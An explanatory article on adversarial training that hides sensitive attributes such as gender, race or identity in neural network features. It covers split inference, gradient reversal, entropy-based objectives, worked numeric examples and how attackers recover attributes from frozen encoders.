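# Adversarial Removal of Sensitive Attributes from Learned Representations

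## Why learned features reveal more than the task needs

Adversarial removal methods train a neural network to produce features that serve one task while concealing a sensitive attribute of the person described, such as sex, race, age or identity. During training, a second network tries to predict that attribute from the features, and the first network changes until the prediction fails. Researchers have applied the idea to face photographs, tweets, speech and medical records. The results are mixed, largely because the network used in training differs from the one later used to recover the attribute.

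### A phone, a photo and a server

Suppose an app reports whether the person in a photo has black hair. The full model is too demanding to run on a phone, so the developers split it in two. The phone runs the first part, the encoder E, which turns the photo x into a long list of numbers, z = E(x). This list is the representation, and its numbers are the features. The phone sends them to a server, where the second part, the task classifier C, uses them to predict the label y, black hair or not. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) attributes a certain level of privacy to this arrangement because the photo never leaves the phone. The arrangement is called split inference, collaborative inference or model partitioning.

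Li, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *DeepObfuscator*, built such a system. They split a standard image network and ran the encoder on Google Pixel phones, where it took about a tenth of a second per photo. One of the server's tasks was to detect black hair. With no defence in place, a classifier trained to infer gender, the sensitive attribute, from the features was right for 97.36% of the faces in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs.

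Ordinary training doesn't discourage this. The encoder's weights change only in response to errors about hair, so whether the features keep other information is incidental, and they are large enough to hold plenty of it. In Li and colleagues' system, the features form a block of 54 by 44 by 128 numbers, over 300,000 in total, although the server needs only a single yes or no. Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) note in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* that such features are often larger than the input. Networks also learn attributes they weren't trained to predict, which Song and Shmatikov (2019) call overlearning in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*.

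### Deleting the column does not delete the attribute

Fairness researchers have long known that withholding the sensitive attribute, which they call "fairness through unawareness", fails. Examples include giving the hair-colour model no gender labels or deleting the age column from a table of patient records. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) attributes the failure to redundant encodings, meaning that other features predict the missing one. A person's name, for example, correlates strongly with gender or ethnicity (*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, 2021), and home location can also act as a proxy (*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, 2025). *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) argues that deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields of a Facebook profile almost surely does not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had predicted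 that men were gay from the sexual preferences of their male friends.

Song and Shmatikov trained a network to predict a mortality index from the medical records of over 55,000 patients, with age information removed. From the network's representation, they could still identify which of nine age bands a patient belonged to 32.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common band would have been right 16% of the time.

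Proxies such as names and addresses can be identified and perhaps deleted along with the sensitive attribute, but proxies in images cannot. The models in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* predicted patients' race from chest X-rays, whereas body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On mammograms, tissue density and age together scored 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the image. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a model's features contained demographic information beyond what three experienced radiologists could read from the same X-rays. If the attribute is spread throughout the input and nobody can locate it, the only option is to change the encoder.

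### Three purposes, and what a leftover leak costs each

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, present privacy, fairness, and insensitivity to where the data came from as the main purposes of removal. All three share the mathematical goal of learning features that keep the information the task needs and drop the attribute, but the consequences of falling short differ a good deal.

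Sharing features is a privacy risk because whoever receives them can choose how to analyze them. If only a large network can recover gender from the features, they still leak gender, whether or not the hair classifier uses that information.

Demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires a decision such as a loan approval to be independent of the protected attribute. Information about the attribute can remain in the features without violating this standard if no decision depends on it, and such unused information exists. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) predicted sex from X-ray features with a score of 0.942. Yet when they subtracted the part of the features that varied linearly with sex, the score for predicting findings such as pneumonia fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder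 to predict, with a score of 0.774, but subtracting the part that varied linearly with it lowered the score for findings by 0.018. The test covers only linear use, since a small neural network could still predict sex after the subtraction.

It is less clear whether removal makes a model fairer. Kim and colleagues removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, and the gaps in performance between the sexes and between age groups did not narrow. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the linear traces of sex, race and age on a different X-ray collection. Before erasure, the model called sick patients under 40 healthy more often than it did sick patients in the largest age group. Erasure reduced that excess from 0.167 to 0.054 with one encoder and from 0.136 to 0.101 with another. The two studies measured different gaps, so they need not conflict,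 but they show that removal does not always even out a model's errors. Askari and Golnari's erasure also left membership inference, which means telling whether a patient's record was in the training data, just as easy as before. This is a separate privacy problem from inferring a patient's attributes.

Decisions that satisfy a fairness rule can also reveal sensitive information. *Fairness Through Awareness* describes an advertiser who must reach HIV-positive people at the same rate as everyone else. The advertiser can obey this rule and still target people with AIDS by showing them the ad and withholding it from other HIV-positive people.

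When the attribute is the source of the data, such as the hospital or camera, the purpose of removing it is domain adaptation, which means making a model trained on one source work on another. Gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's correction before it reaches the encoder, was first used for this purpose, according to *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues, 2019). A remaining trace of the camera doesn't expose anyone. It matters only if the hair classifier relies on it and then does worse on photos from another camera, which anyone with labelled photos from that camera can check. A method can therefore work well for domain adaptation and still leave a leak that would invalidate a privacy claim.

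### Train, freeze, release, attack

Privacy claims depend on the order in which the defender and the attacker act. The defender first trains the encoder and the task classifier, usually against a training adversary that simulates the threat. The defender then freezes the encoder's weights and releases features. The attacker starts only after that, and has unlimited time to attack an encoder that no longer changes.

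Features may be released one photo at a time, as in the app, or as a whole dataset. In Friedrich and colleagues' scheme, a central provider trains and freezes an encoder for medical text. Hospitals run their own records through it and pool the resulting vectors in a public dataset. Nobody can recall this dataset if a better attack appears later.

A fair test has to train the attacker after the encoder is finished. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, train a new attacker network on the encoder's output once the whole system has been trained. Singh, Chopra and colleagues, in *DISCO*, likewise separate the "proxy adversary" used during training, which is only the defender's guess at what the real adversary will do, from the real one that comes later.

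### What the attacker may hold

Every attacker holds some released features but needs labeled examples to learn which patterns in them go with which gender. Song and Shmatikov give the usual method. The attacker collects photos with gender labels, passes them through the encoder, trains a classifier to predict the labels from the resulting features, and applies it to the victim's features. The photos need not come from the same collection as the victim's, but the attacker does need query access, the ability to put a photo in and see features come out. This requirement is easy to meet for an encoder inside a phone app, because the attacker can install the app.

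Sometimes the attacker does not need the encoder. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a data custodian who shares X-ray features so that others can train detectors for a collapsed lung. The features may also show whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past invasive treatment. A participating hospital knows from its own records which of its patients had one. It can train a model on those patients' released features and use it to infer which patients at other hospitals had a chest tube.

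An attacker who has the encoder's weights can also run an inversion attack, which generates an image and adjusts it until its features match the victim's. The result is a picture of the person. Singh and colleagues rate this the stronger threat because it needs no labelled examples. Measurements by Hoefler and colleagues suggest otherwise. They reconstructed small photographs from features and scored the results for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. An attacker with only the weights reached 0.436, while one that trained a decoder on its own similar images reached 0.559. When the client sent only the positions of its largest features, without their values, the scores were 0.059 and 0.428. Training the decoder on as few as 100 images was enough for it to score higher. Face photos are easy to get, so testing a defence of the hair-colour app against only the attacker without a decoder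 is not a serious test.

### Measuring a leak

An attacker who ignores the features still gets some answers right. If half the users are women, a coin toss gives the right gender 50% of the time. If the groups are unequal, the best blind strategy is to always guess the largest one. This scored 16% on Song and Shmatikov's nine age bands, where picking a band at random would average 11%. Leakage is the attacker's success rate minus this blind score, or chance level, and for age it was 16.5 percentage points. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prefer to take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. The age attack about doubles the blind score, so its leakage on this scale is roughly 1.

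Elazar and Goldberg define an attribute as leaked if one can train a classifier to predict it better than chance, and as guarded otherwise. One classifier's failure doesn't prove that the attribute is guarded, because another might succeed.

Accuracy is hard to interpret when groups differ greatly in size, and many medical studies report AUROC instead (the 0-to-1 scores for X-rays above are AUROCs). AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random person with the attribute higher than a random person without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 however rare the attribute is. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, has the same baseline when there are two groups. A classifier in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) predicted sex from brain-scan features with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.95.

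The right baseline is sometimes higher than chance, because the server is supposed to learn the hair colour, and hair colour may itself be correlated with another attribute. If 70% of one group and 30% of an equally large second group have black hair, anyone who knows the hair colour can guess the group correctly 70% of the time without seeing the features. Stadler and colleagues call this the fundamental leakage of the task. In the terminology of He and colleagues, the inference is imputation, and "conditional leakage" refers only to what the features add among people who share the same task label.

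Training requires a finer measure than whether each prediction is right or wrong, and cross-entropy provides one. It is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer, averaged over examples. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 0.15 bits when that probability is 0.9, 1 bit when it is 0.5, and 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. A predictor that always answers fifty-fifty on a binary attribute therefore scores exactly 1 bit, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. One of Friedrich and colleagues' training procedures steers the adversary's loss towards this value.

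Entropy is the lowest average cross-entropy that anyone can reach without seeing the features:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

where the sum runs over the possible values s of the attribute S. A fair binary attribute has 1 bit of entropy. An attribute that only 10% of people have is easier to guess, and has 0.47. Mutual information, I(S;Z), is the amount of this uncertainty that the features Z remove. Zhao and colleagues connect all three quantities: the lowest cross-entropy any attacker can reach with the features in hand is

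H(S|Z) = H(S) − I(S;Z)

Suppose the users split evenly by gender, so each user's gender carries 1 bit of uncertainty. If the best possible attacker can use the features to predict gender with 90% confidence on every photo, and is right 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The features therefore reveal 0.53 bits.

Features can reveal information about a sensitive attribute even when they don't improve the accuracy of predicting it. Suppose 10% of people have a medical condition, and the features divide people into two equal groups, with rates of 2% in the first and 18% in the second. "No" is still the best guess for everyone, so accuracy stays at the chance level of 90%. But the features carry about 0.06 bits of information about the condition, and people in the second group are nine times as likely to have it.

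Zhao and colleagues' equation describes the best possible attacker, and a particular network can do worse. If a training adversary's loss stays at 1 bit on an evenly split binary attribute, the features may contain no information about the attribute, or the adversary may have been trained badly.

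## How the encoder is trained against an adversary

Ordinary training leaves information about gender in the hair-colour app's features because nothing in the encoder's loss penalises it. Adversarial training adds a penalty based on how well a training adversary predicts gender from the features. The developers discard the adversary after training, so the phone runs an encoder of the same size and speed as before.

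### Three networks and two losses

Each training example has three parts: a photo x, a hair label y and a gender label s. The defender therefore has to collect the very attribute that the features should hide. From the features z = E(x), the task classifier C computes a probability for each hair label, and the training adversary A computes a probability for each gender. Each classifier has its own cross-entropy loss, L_task for hair and L_adv for gender. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, combined two such losses into one objective:

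min over E, C, max over A: [ L_task − λ · L_adv ]

The adversary A affects only L_adv, which has a minus sign, so maximising over A minimises L_adv. A therefore learns to predict gender as well as it can, while C learns to predict hair. The encoder affects both losses and is trained to lower the error on hair while raising the error on gender. The weight λ (lambda) sets the trade-off between the two, so raising the adversary's loss by one unit offsets λ units of extra task loss.

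The task loss also stops the encoder from producing the same features for every input. Edwards and Storkey (2015) point out in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that such features would defeat any adversary but would also be useless for predicting hair colour.

Both losses can also be used with data other than photos and labels other than yes-or-no. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025) applies the scheme to flood aid in Bangladesh. Its task network is trained with squared error to predict the amount of damage, and its encoder learns to hide the district from the adversary.

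### What the weight does

At λ = 0, the adversary has no effect on the encoder's training. In *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of raising λ, using a slightly different encoder loss. They trained networks to recognise facial expressions while hiding whose face it was. On 55,767 synthetic images of six cartoon characters, raising λ from 0 to 3.5 cut the adversary's accuracy at identifying the character from 99.97% to 63.63%, where chance was 19.83%. Accuracy on expressions fell only from 97.36% to 96.05%. But at λ = 4.5, both accuracies fell to chance.

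Expression accuracy fell much more on a collection of just 213 photographs of ten women, from 39.19% to 25.68%, while identity accuracy fell from 44.59% to 21.62%. Feutry and colleagues attribute the loss in expression accuracy to the small sample and the conflict between the two tasks. All the identity figures come from the adversary used in training, so a newly trained attacker might identify people more accurately.

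A good λ for one project is a poor guide to the next. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) used 1 for predicting income and credit ratings, 2 for recognising faces under different lighting and 8 for translation. *Minimax Filter* (Hamm, 2016) puts the weight on the task loss instead, so its setting of 10 corresponds to a λ of 0.1.

The weight can also change during training. An untrained adversary's errors say little about where the attribute sits in the features, so Ganin and Lempitsky start λ at 0 and raise it towards 1:

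λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. The weight reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

### Taking turns

Neural networks learn by following gradients. The gradient of a loss gives, for each weight in the network, how fast the loss rises as that weight grows, and training moves every weight a small step the opposite way. Here the encoder and the adversary have to move in opposite directions on the same loss. The simplest solution is to update them in turn:

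```
repeat:
    # adversary's turn: E and C stay fixed
    draw a batch of examples (x, y, s)
    z = E(x)
    change A to lower L_adv(A(z), s)

    # defender's turn: A stays fixed
    draw a batch of examples (x, y, s)
    z = E(x)
    change E and C to lower L_task(C(z), y) − λ · L_adv(A(z), s)
```

Researchers differ on how long each turn of training should last. Edwards and Storkey switch after every batch. Hamm trains the adversary and the task classifier as close to their optimum as possible before each encoder step, which comes nearest to the min-max objective but takes the most computation. Feutry and colleagues train the encoder and task classifier first, then the adversary alone, before alternating between the two sides, with several passes through the data for each. Li and colleagues, who built the hair-colour system, use a cycle of four batches. The encoder trains on the first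 two, against one adversary that reconstructs the photo and another that predicts private attributes. Both adversaries train on the third batch, and the task classifier trains on the fourth.

The encoder and adversary have to stay roughly matched in strength. Edwards and Storkey observe that the encoder gets only weak gradients from a far superior adversary and uninformative gradients from a poor one. They tried skipping the adversary's update when its accuracy exceeded 90% and the encoder's update when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes improved the results.

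### One pass with a reversed gradient

Ganin and Lempitsky found a way to train all three networks at once. Software for neural networks computes gradients by backpropagation: it starts at the loss and works back through the layers, handing each layer the gradient from the layer above. Between the encoder and the adversary they inserted a gradient reversal layer, R, which has no weights of its own. On the way forward it passes the features on unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ:

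R(z) = z  and  dR/dz = −λI

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. No ordinary function satisfies both equations, because the first implies a derivative of I, which contradicts the second. Ganin and Lempitsky call R a "pseudo-function". R is easy to program because the software lets a developer specify the forward and backward computations separately.

```
repeat:
    draw a batch of examples (x, y, s)
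    z = E(x)
    r = R(z)        # forward: r equals z; backward: gradient times −λ
    loss = L_task(C(z), y) + L_adv(A(r), s)
    compute all gradients of loss by backpropagation
    move the weights of E, C and A one step against their gradients
```

The two losses now have a plus sign between them, and every network simply minimises the sum. The adversary sits above the reversal, so it receives its true gradient and gets better at predicting gender. The encoder sits below and receives the flipped one. With step size μ, and θ for the weights of each network, the updates are:

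θ_E ← θ_E − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_E − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_E)

θ_C ← θ_C − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_C

θ_A ← θ_A − μ ∂L_adv/∂θ_A

In a second common version, used by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, the reversal layer multiplies by −1 and λ goes in front of the adversary's loss. The encoder's update is the same, but the adversary's step is λ times as large, so under plain gradient descent a small λ also slows the adversary's learning. Both versions remain in use. *Toward Equitable Recovery* keeps λ inside the layer. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) puts λ in front of the loss, in a model that predicts a hiring score for each job candidate while an adversary predicts the candidate's gender. *FedAU2* (2025) does the same to remove gender or age from a recommender system's user profiles.

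The evidence is mixed on whether updating the encoder and adversary in a single pass works as well as alternating between them. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) replaced a three-step procedure with single-pass gradient reversal, which matched its performance at labelling image pixels and trained faster. Xie and colleagues also chose the single pass, citing an earlier finding that it is easier to optimise because the two sides stay in step.

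Feutry and colleagues found the opposite when hiding which of 30 people had written a digit. With simultaneous updates, the network ended up either barely anonymised or stripped of most features useful for reading the digit, and for many values of λ, chance determined which. Alternating the updates produced results between these extremes. Friedrich and colleagues also could not get sufficiently resistant features of medical text from single-pass training, and switched to Feutry and colleagues' procedure. But that procedure also changes the encoder's loss, so their experience doesn't show that alternating made the difference.

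*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) takes a middle course. It keeps the reversal layer but sets the adversary's learning rate to five times the encoder's, so that the adversary can keep up with the encoder.

### One reversal step by hand

In the smallest example, the encoder and the adversary have one weight each, w and a. The encoder computes z = wx. The adversary predicts that the attribute is 1 with probability sigmoid(az), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose x = 1, w = 1, a = 2, λ = 1 and the person's true attribute is 1.

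Going forward, z = 1 and the adversary's probability is sigmoid(2) = 0.881. It is fairly confident and correct, and its loss, −ln 0.881, is 0.127. Going back, the gradient of this loss at z is the adversary's weight times its error:

2 × (0.881 − 1) = −0.238

The minus sign means the loss would fall if z grew. Since x = 1, the gradient for w is the same. Without the reversal, a step of size 0.5 would raise w to 1 + 0.5 × 0.238 = 1.119, strengthening the cue and making the attribute easier for the adversary to predict. The reversal layer turns −0.238 into +0.238, so w falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.238 = 0.881. (This matches the adversary's probability only by coincidence.) Training on a person with x = −1 and attribute 0 would lower w by the same amount.

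If the adversary's weight a stayed at 2, its probability for the true attribute would now be 0.853 and its loss 0.159. But the adversary also learns in the same pass, and a grows to 2.06, which raises the probability to 0.860. Shrinking w hides the attribute only when w reaches zero, because a larger a can make up for a smaller w. Nothing in the update makes w stop at zero, so some later schemes change the encoder's loss.

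The example also shows why an overconfident adversary gives the encoder little training signal. If a were 10, the adversary's probability would be 0.99995 and the gradient at z would be only −0.0005, about one five-hundredth of its previous value.

### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

Suppose the encoder is fixed and the adversary gives attribute value s the probability q(s|z) after receiving features z. Let p(s|z) be the true share of people with attribute s among everyone whose features are z. The adversary's average loss then splits into two parts:

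L_adv = H(S|Z) + average over z of KL(p ‖ q)

The first part is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the features are known. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when q and p agree.

In the earlier example, the best attacker predicts gender with 90% confidence, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. An adversary that makes the same guesses but assigns only 70% probability to each has a loss of 0.64 bits. The loss is 0.17 bits higher only because the adversary is underconfident, so the increase adds no privacy.

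A perfect adversary has no second part, so its loss is the minimum in Zhao and colleagues' equation:

min over A of L_adv = H(S|Z) = H(S) − I(S;Z)

The entropy H(S) depends on the population, and the encoder cannot change it. An encoder that maximises a perfect adversary's loss therefore minimises the mutual information I(S;Z). If the loss reaches H(S), the mutual information is zero and no attacker can do better than guessing.

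Xie and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the task classifier, whose lowest possible loss is H(Y|Z). Only the encoder is then left in the objective:

min over E: [ H(Y|Z) − λ H(S|Z) ]

They distinguish two situations. Lighting is unrelated to who is in a photograph, so an encoder can discard the lighting and keep the identity in full. With enough capacity, the best encoder is the same for every positive λ. But age helps to predict savings, so the two terms conflict and λ sets the balance between them. The terms also conflict for the two groups of which 70% and 30% have black hair. Features that reveal hair colour perfectly and nothing else still carry 0.12 bits of information about the group. No training procedure can remove that information without making some of the hair predictions less certain.

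The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The adversary must always be the best possible response to the current encoder. It must also have unlimited capacity, so that it can represent any relationship between features and attribute, and Xie and colleagues assume this for all three networks. The averages must be taken over the true distribution of people, but developers have only a sample. When the adversary falls short of its best response, its loss exceeds H(S|Z), and the features seem to reveal less about the attribute than they do.

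Hamm bounded the error due to sampling for the simplest case, in which the encoder and both classifiers are linear and of limited size. The features learned from N examples fall short of the best achievable combination of privacy and utility by at most a constant divided by √N, so quadrupling the data halves the bound. The bound applies only to linear adversaries.

Training may not reach the solution, even with the right networks and plenty of data. Methods for min-max problems work best when the objective is shaped like a saddle, curving upwards for the minimising player and downwards for the maximising player. Hamm shows that the privacy part of the objective curves downwards for both players, even with a linear encoder and a linear adversary. Edwards and Storkey describe their alternating updates as a heuristic with no formal guarantee of convergence.

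### From domain adaptation to anonymity

Edwards and Storkey trace the idea to a 1991 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used adversaries to learn codes in which no unit could be predicted from the others. The idea returned in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Ganin and Lempitsky posted their paper that September, and it appeared at a conference in 2015.

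"Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation" used gradient reversal to adapt a network from labelled source images to unlabelled target images, not to remove a sensitive attribute. The adversary predicted which of the two sets an image came from. In one experiment, the source was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the target was the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs. A network trained on the plain digits classified 57.49% of the blended ones correctly. Gradient reversal raised this to 81.49%, compared with 98.91% for a network trained on labelled target images. The method failed to adapt from MNIST to photographs of house numbers. All these tests measured accuracy on the target images, not what an attacker could still learn about an image's origin.

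Edwards and Storkey trained the adversary to predict a person's sex or race. Classifiers used the encoder's output to predict income from census data or hospital readmission from patient records. In a second application, they removed surnames printed across photographs of faces. They trained the network on separate collections of photographs with and without names, with no photograph appearing in both forms. The training signal came from an adversary that tried to distinguish the cleaned photographs from those that had no name to begin with.

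Hamm, who published a first version in 2015, adapted the scheme to defend against attackers. He measures privacy by the error of the most capable adversary and assumes that the encoder learns from public data, so it protects only people who use it later. One test used motion-sensor data from the phones of 15 people. Before filtering, a classifier recognised the activity, such as walking or sitting, 97% of the time and the person 70% of the time. His best encoder reduced recognition of the person to nearly the chance level of 6.7%. In a smile-detection test on face images, accuracy on gender fell from 90% to nearly 50%. The training adversary and the classifiers that tested the features were all logistic regressions, so the results don't cover an attacker with a more powerful model.

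Xie and colleagues generalised the method to attributes with many values, such as the language of a sentence. Their encoder receives the attribute as an input. They reasoned that a network can correct for dim lighting more easily if the lighting level is one of its inputs. To use this method, the hair-colour app would have to ask users for their gender. On a census dataset, their features predicted income with 84.4% accuracy, against 81.3% and 82.3% for two earlier methods, while a logistic regression predicted age from them no better than always guessing the majority group. This is again a weak test, because logistic regression detects only linear traces.

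Feutry and colleagues treated identity as the sensitive attribute, so their adversary chose among as many as 30 people, whereas Ganin and Lempitsky's chose between two domains. They first tried an objective similar to Ganin and Lempitsky's, but training was unstable, so they changed the encoder's target to drive the adversary towards random guessing and no further.

Gradient reversal is still the usual starting point. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) calls it the foundational strategy for adversarial removal in speech systems. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which studies the vectors that language models export, describes it as widely used.

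### Guarding the features or guarding the decision

In all of these schemes except the removal of surnames, the adversary receives the encoder's features. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) give it the model's final prediction instead. One of their models predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the adversary tries to infer the person's sex from the predicted probability.

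The adversary's inputs and training examples determine which fairness standard the model learns. If the adversary receives only the prediction, the model moves towards demographic parity. If it also receives the true income label, the goal becomes equality of odds, meaning that the model's error rates are the same for both sexes. This adversary can already use the link between true income and sex, so the prediction helps it only by adding information about sex that the true label lacks. Training the adversary only on people with one true label, such as those who earn over $50,000, leads to equality of opportunity, which requires equal treatment only within that group.

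Zhang and colleagues also remove the part of the task gradient that helps the adversary before they apply the adversarial term. Otherwise, the task gradient could outweigh the adversarial term. For example, if the task gradient moved the model 3 units in a direction that helps the adversary and the adversarial term moved it back by 1, the model would still move 2 units in that direction.

On the census data, overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5% and the error rates of the two sexes became nearly equal:

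| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to earn over $50,000 | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners predicted to earn less | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Women who earned over $50,000 gained almost nothing. The gap closed because the model began to overlook more of the men who did.

In their toy example, the model receives the sensitive attribute r and a correlated measurement u. Trained normally, it bases its prediction on roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. Trained for demographic parity, it uses 0.6u − 0.6r. The prediction no longer depends on r because the model uses r to subtract its influence from u. Even with this kind of adversary, anyone with access to the model's inputs or early layers could still recover the attribute.

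An adversary on the output thus protects only one decision. That can be enough for a bank that keeps its model in-house and releases only a yes or no, but it doesn't help the hair-colour app, whose server receives the features themselves.

Clean features protect much more, because no later computation can add information about the attribute that the features lack. Edwards and Storkey give a version of this for fairness. If the adversary could itself have learned a classifier that uses the features, that classifier's rates of positive predictions for two groups differ by at most the best adversary's advantage in telling the groups apart. One organisation can therefore clean the features and let others build models on them. For fairness, the adversary only has to be able to learn the classifiers that people will actually use, but a privacy attacker may use any model.

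Protecting the output is easier in one respect, because the adversary examines only a single probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very simple adversary is enough when the label and the attribute are both categories, however complex the predicting model is. In the hair-colour app, the adversary has to search more than 300,000 numbers for any trace of gender, and it is much harder to know whether it has found the best way to do so.

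## Why fooling the training adversary can leave the attribute in place

A training adversary's loss can rise while the features keep all their information about the attribute. The encoder can reverse the cue that the adversary relies on, keep changing the features while the adversary is still adapting to earlier ones, or leave the attribute in a form that the adversary cannot detect. An attacker can then recover the attribute by training a new classifier on the finished features.

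### A cue with its sign reversed

Suppose the representation is a single number z, which is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and the two groups are equally large. The adversary estimates the probability that a person is a woman as sigmoid(2z). It assigns a probability of 0.88 to each person's true group, and its loss is 0.13.

Now the encoder swaps the signs, so that women get −1 and men +1. If the adversary hasn't changed, it assigns a probability of only 0.12 to each person's true group, and its loss jumps to 2.13. Guessing fifty-fifty would give a loss of 0.69, so the swap scores far better on the encoder's objective than features that reveal nothing. But the features still carry 1 bit of information about gender, as they did before the swap, so an attacker who fits a new classifier learns that −1 now means "woman" and is right every time.

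Exaggerating the reversed cue raises the adversary's loss even further. Features of −2 and +2 bring it to 4.02, and larger magnitudes increase it without limit.

Gradient reversal can reach this state through ordinary training steps. If the one-weight encoder from the earlier worked example starts at w = 1, with a step size of 0.5 and an adversary whose weight stays at 2, the fifth step brings w to −0.06, close to the point where the features reveal nothing. But the gradient there is more than four times as large as at the start, and two steps later w is −1.36.

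In real training the adversary also learns. Once it has adjusted to the new signs, its loss falls, and the encoder's objective then favors swapping them back. Swapping helps the encoder only when the adversary lags behind, because an adversary that always gave its best response would have a loss close to zero with either sign.

Any adversary can reach a loss of H(S), the entropy of the attribute, without using the features, so a higher loss is a warning that the adversary is out of date or badly fitted. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes an age predictor whose adversary's loss rose during training and then levelled off, and treats this as a sign that the encoder was suppressing the protected attributes. Reversed cues would also make the loss rise. The paper's other measure, the correlation between predicted and true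 attribute values, is more useful for detecting reversed cues, which would make it strongly negative.

### Aiming for doubt instead of error

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, trace the problem to an objective that rewards making the adversary wrong rather than uncertain. In their example, an attribute has three possible values, and the first is correct for a given person. One adversary assigns the values probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, while another assigns 0.33 to each. The first adversary's answer is more informative, but both have the same loss because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct value.

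They leave the adversary's objective alone and change the encoder's:

adversary: min over A: L_adv

encoder and task classifier: min over E, C: [ L_task + α · KL(q ‖ u) ]

Here q stands for the adversary's probabilities, u gives each of the attribute's m values probability 1/m, and α plays the role of λ. The divergence equals ln m − H(q), so minimising it maximises H(q), the entropy of the adversary's answer. This makes the game non-zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss. In the example with z = ±1, the entropy is 0.37 with either sign, so the encoder gains nothing by swapping the signs. The entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69 only at z = 0.

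The encoder's step also needs no sensitive labels, since the entropy depends only on the adversary's output. The encoder can therefore train on data from people who have not disclosed the attribute, although the adversary still needs some labelled examples.

The older objective maximizes the adversary's average loss, and the new one maximizes the average entropy of its predictions. An optimal adversary's probabilities match the true shares of each attribute value, so both quantities equal H(S|Z). This casts doubt on Roy and Boddeti's argument that the older objective is inferior even when the adversary is optimal because it makes the encoder more certain about the wrong values. The new objective helps when the adversary is not optimal, as is usual in practice.

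Roy and Boddeti tested their encoders by freezing them and training new attackers. In a small experiment with points from four clusters, the attacker recovered the sensitive attribute 63% of the time, compared with 70% under the older objective. On the Extended Yale B photographs, which show 38 people lit from five directions, the encoder had to preserve the person's identity while hiding the direction of the light. The attacker identified the direction in 40.2% of the photographs, compared with 57% for the method of Xie and colleagues, and both methods recognised the person 89% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, so the features still revealed a good deal about the direction of the light.

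On census data, the attacker's accuracy on gender was 65.5% with the entropy objective and 67.7% with the older one. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021) puts chance level on this dataset at 67.8%. Neither attacker beat chance, so these results cannot show which encoder hides gender better.

### Swapped identities

Entropy neither rewards nor penalises a reversed cue, because its value is the same whichever answer the adversary favours. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, argue that this is a problem when the attribute has many values, such as the identities of thousands of people. The encoder can disguise person A as person B and person B as person C. The adversary then names the wrong person, but an attacker who learns the substitutions can reverse them. Klein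 and Nabi also saw accuracy oscillate during training with plain entropy.

The proposed method, focal entropy, sorts the possible identities for each photo into a small group of the most similar people (16 on CelebA) and a large group of everyone else. The encoder then maximises the adversary's uncertainty within each group separately, so confusion among people who look alike counts for more. Several people tend to end up resembling the same "hub" identity, and this many-to-one mapping destroys information that a one-to-one swap would preserve. If the similar group is very small, the method behaves like plain entropy, and if it is very large, everyone ends up resembling a single hub.

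Their encoder also splits its output in two. One half is used for the task, and the other captures information about identity. The developers discard the identity half after training.

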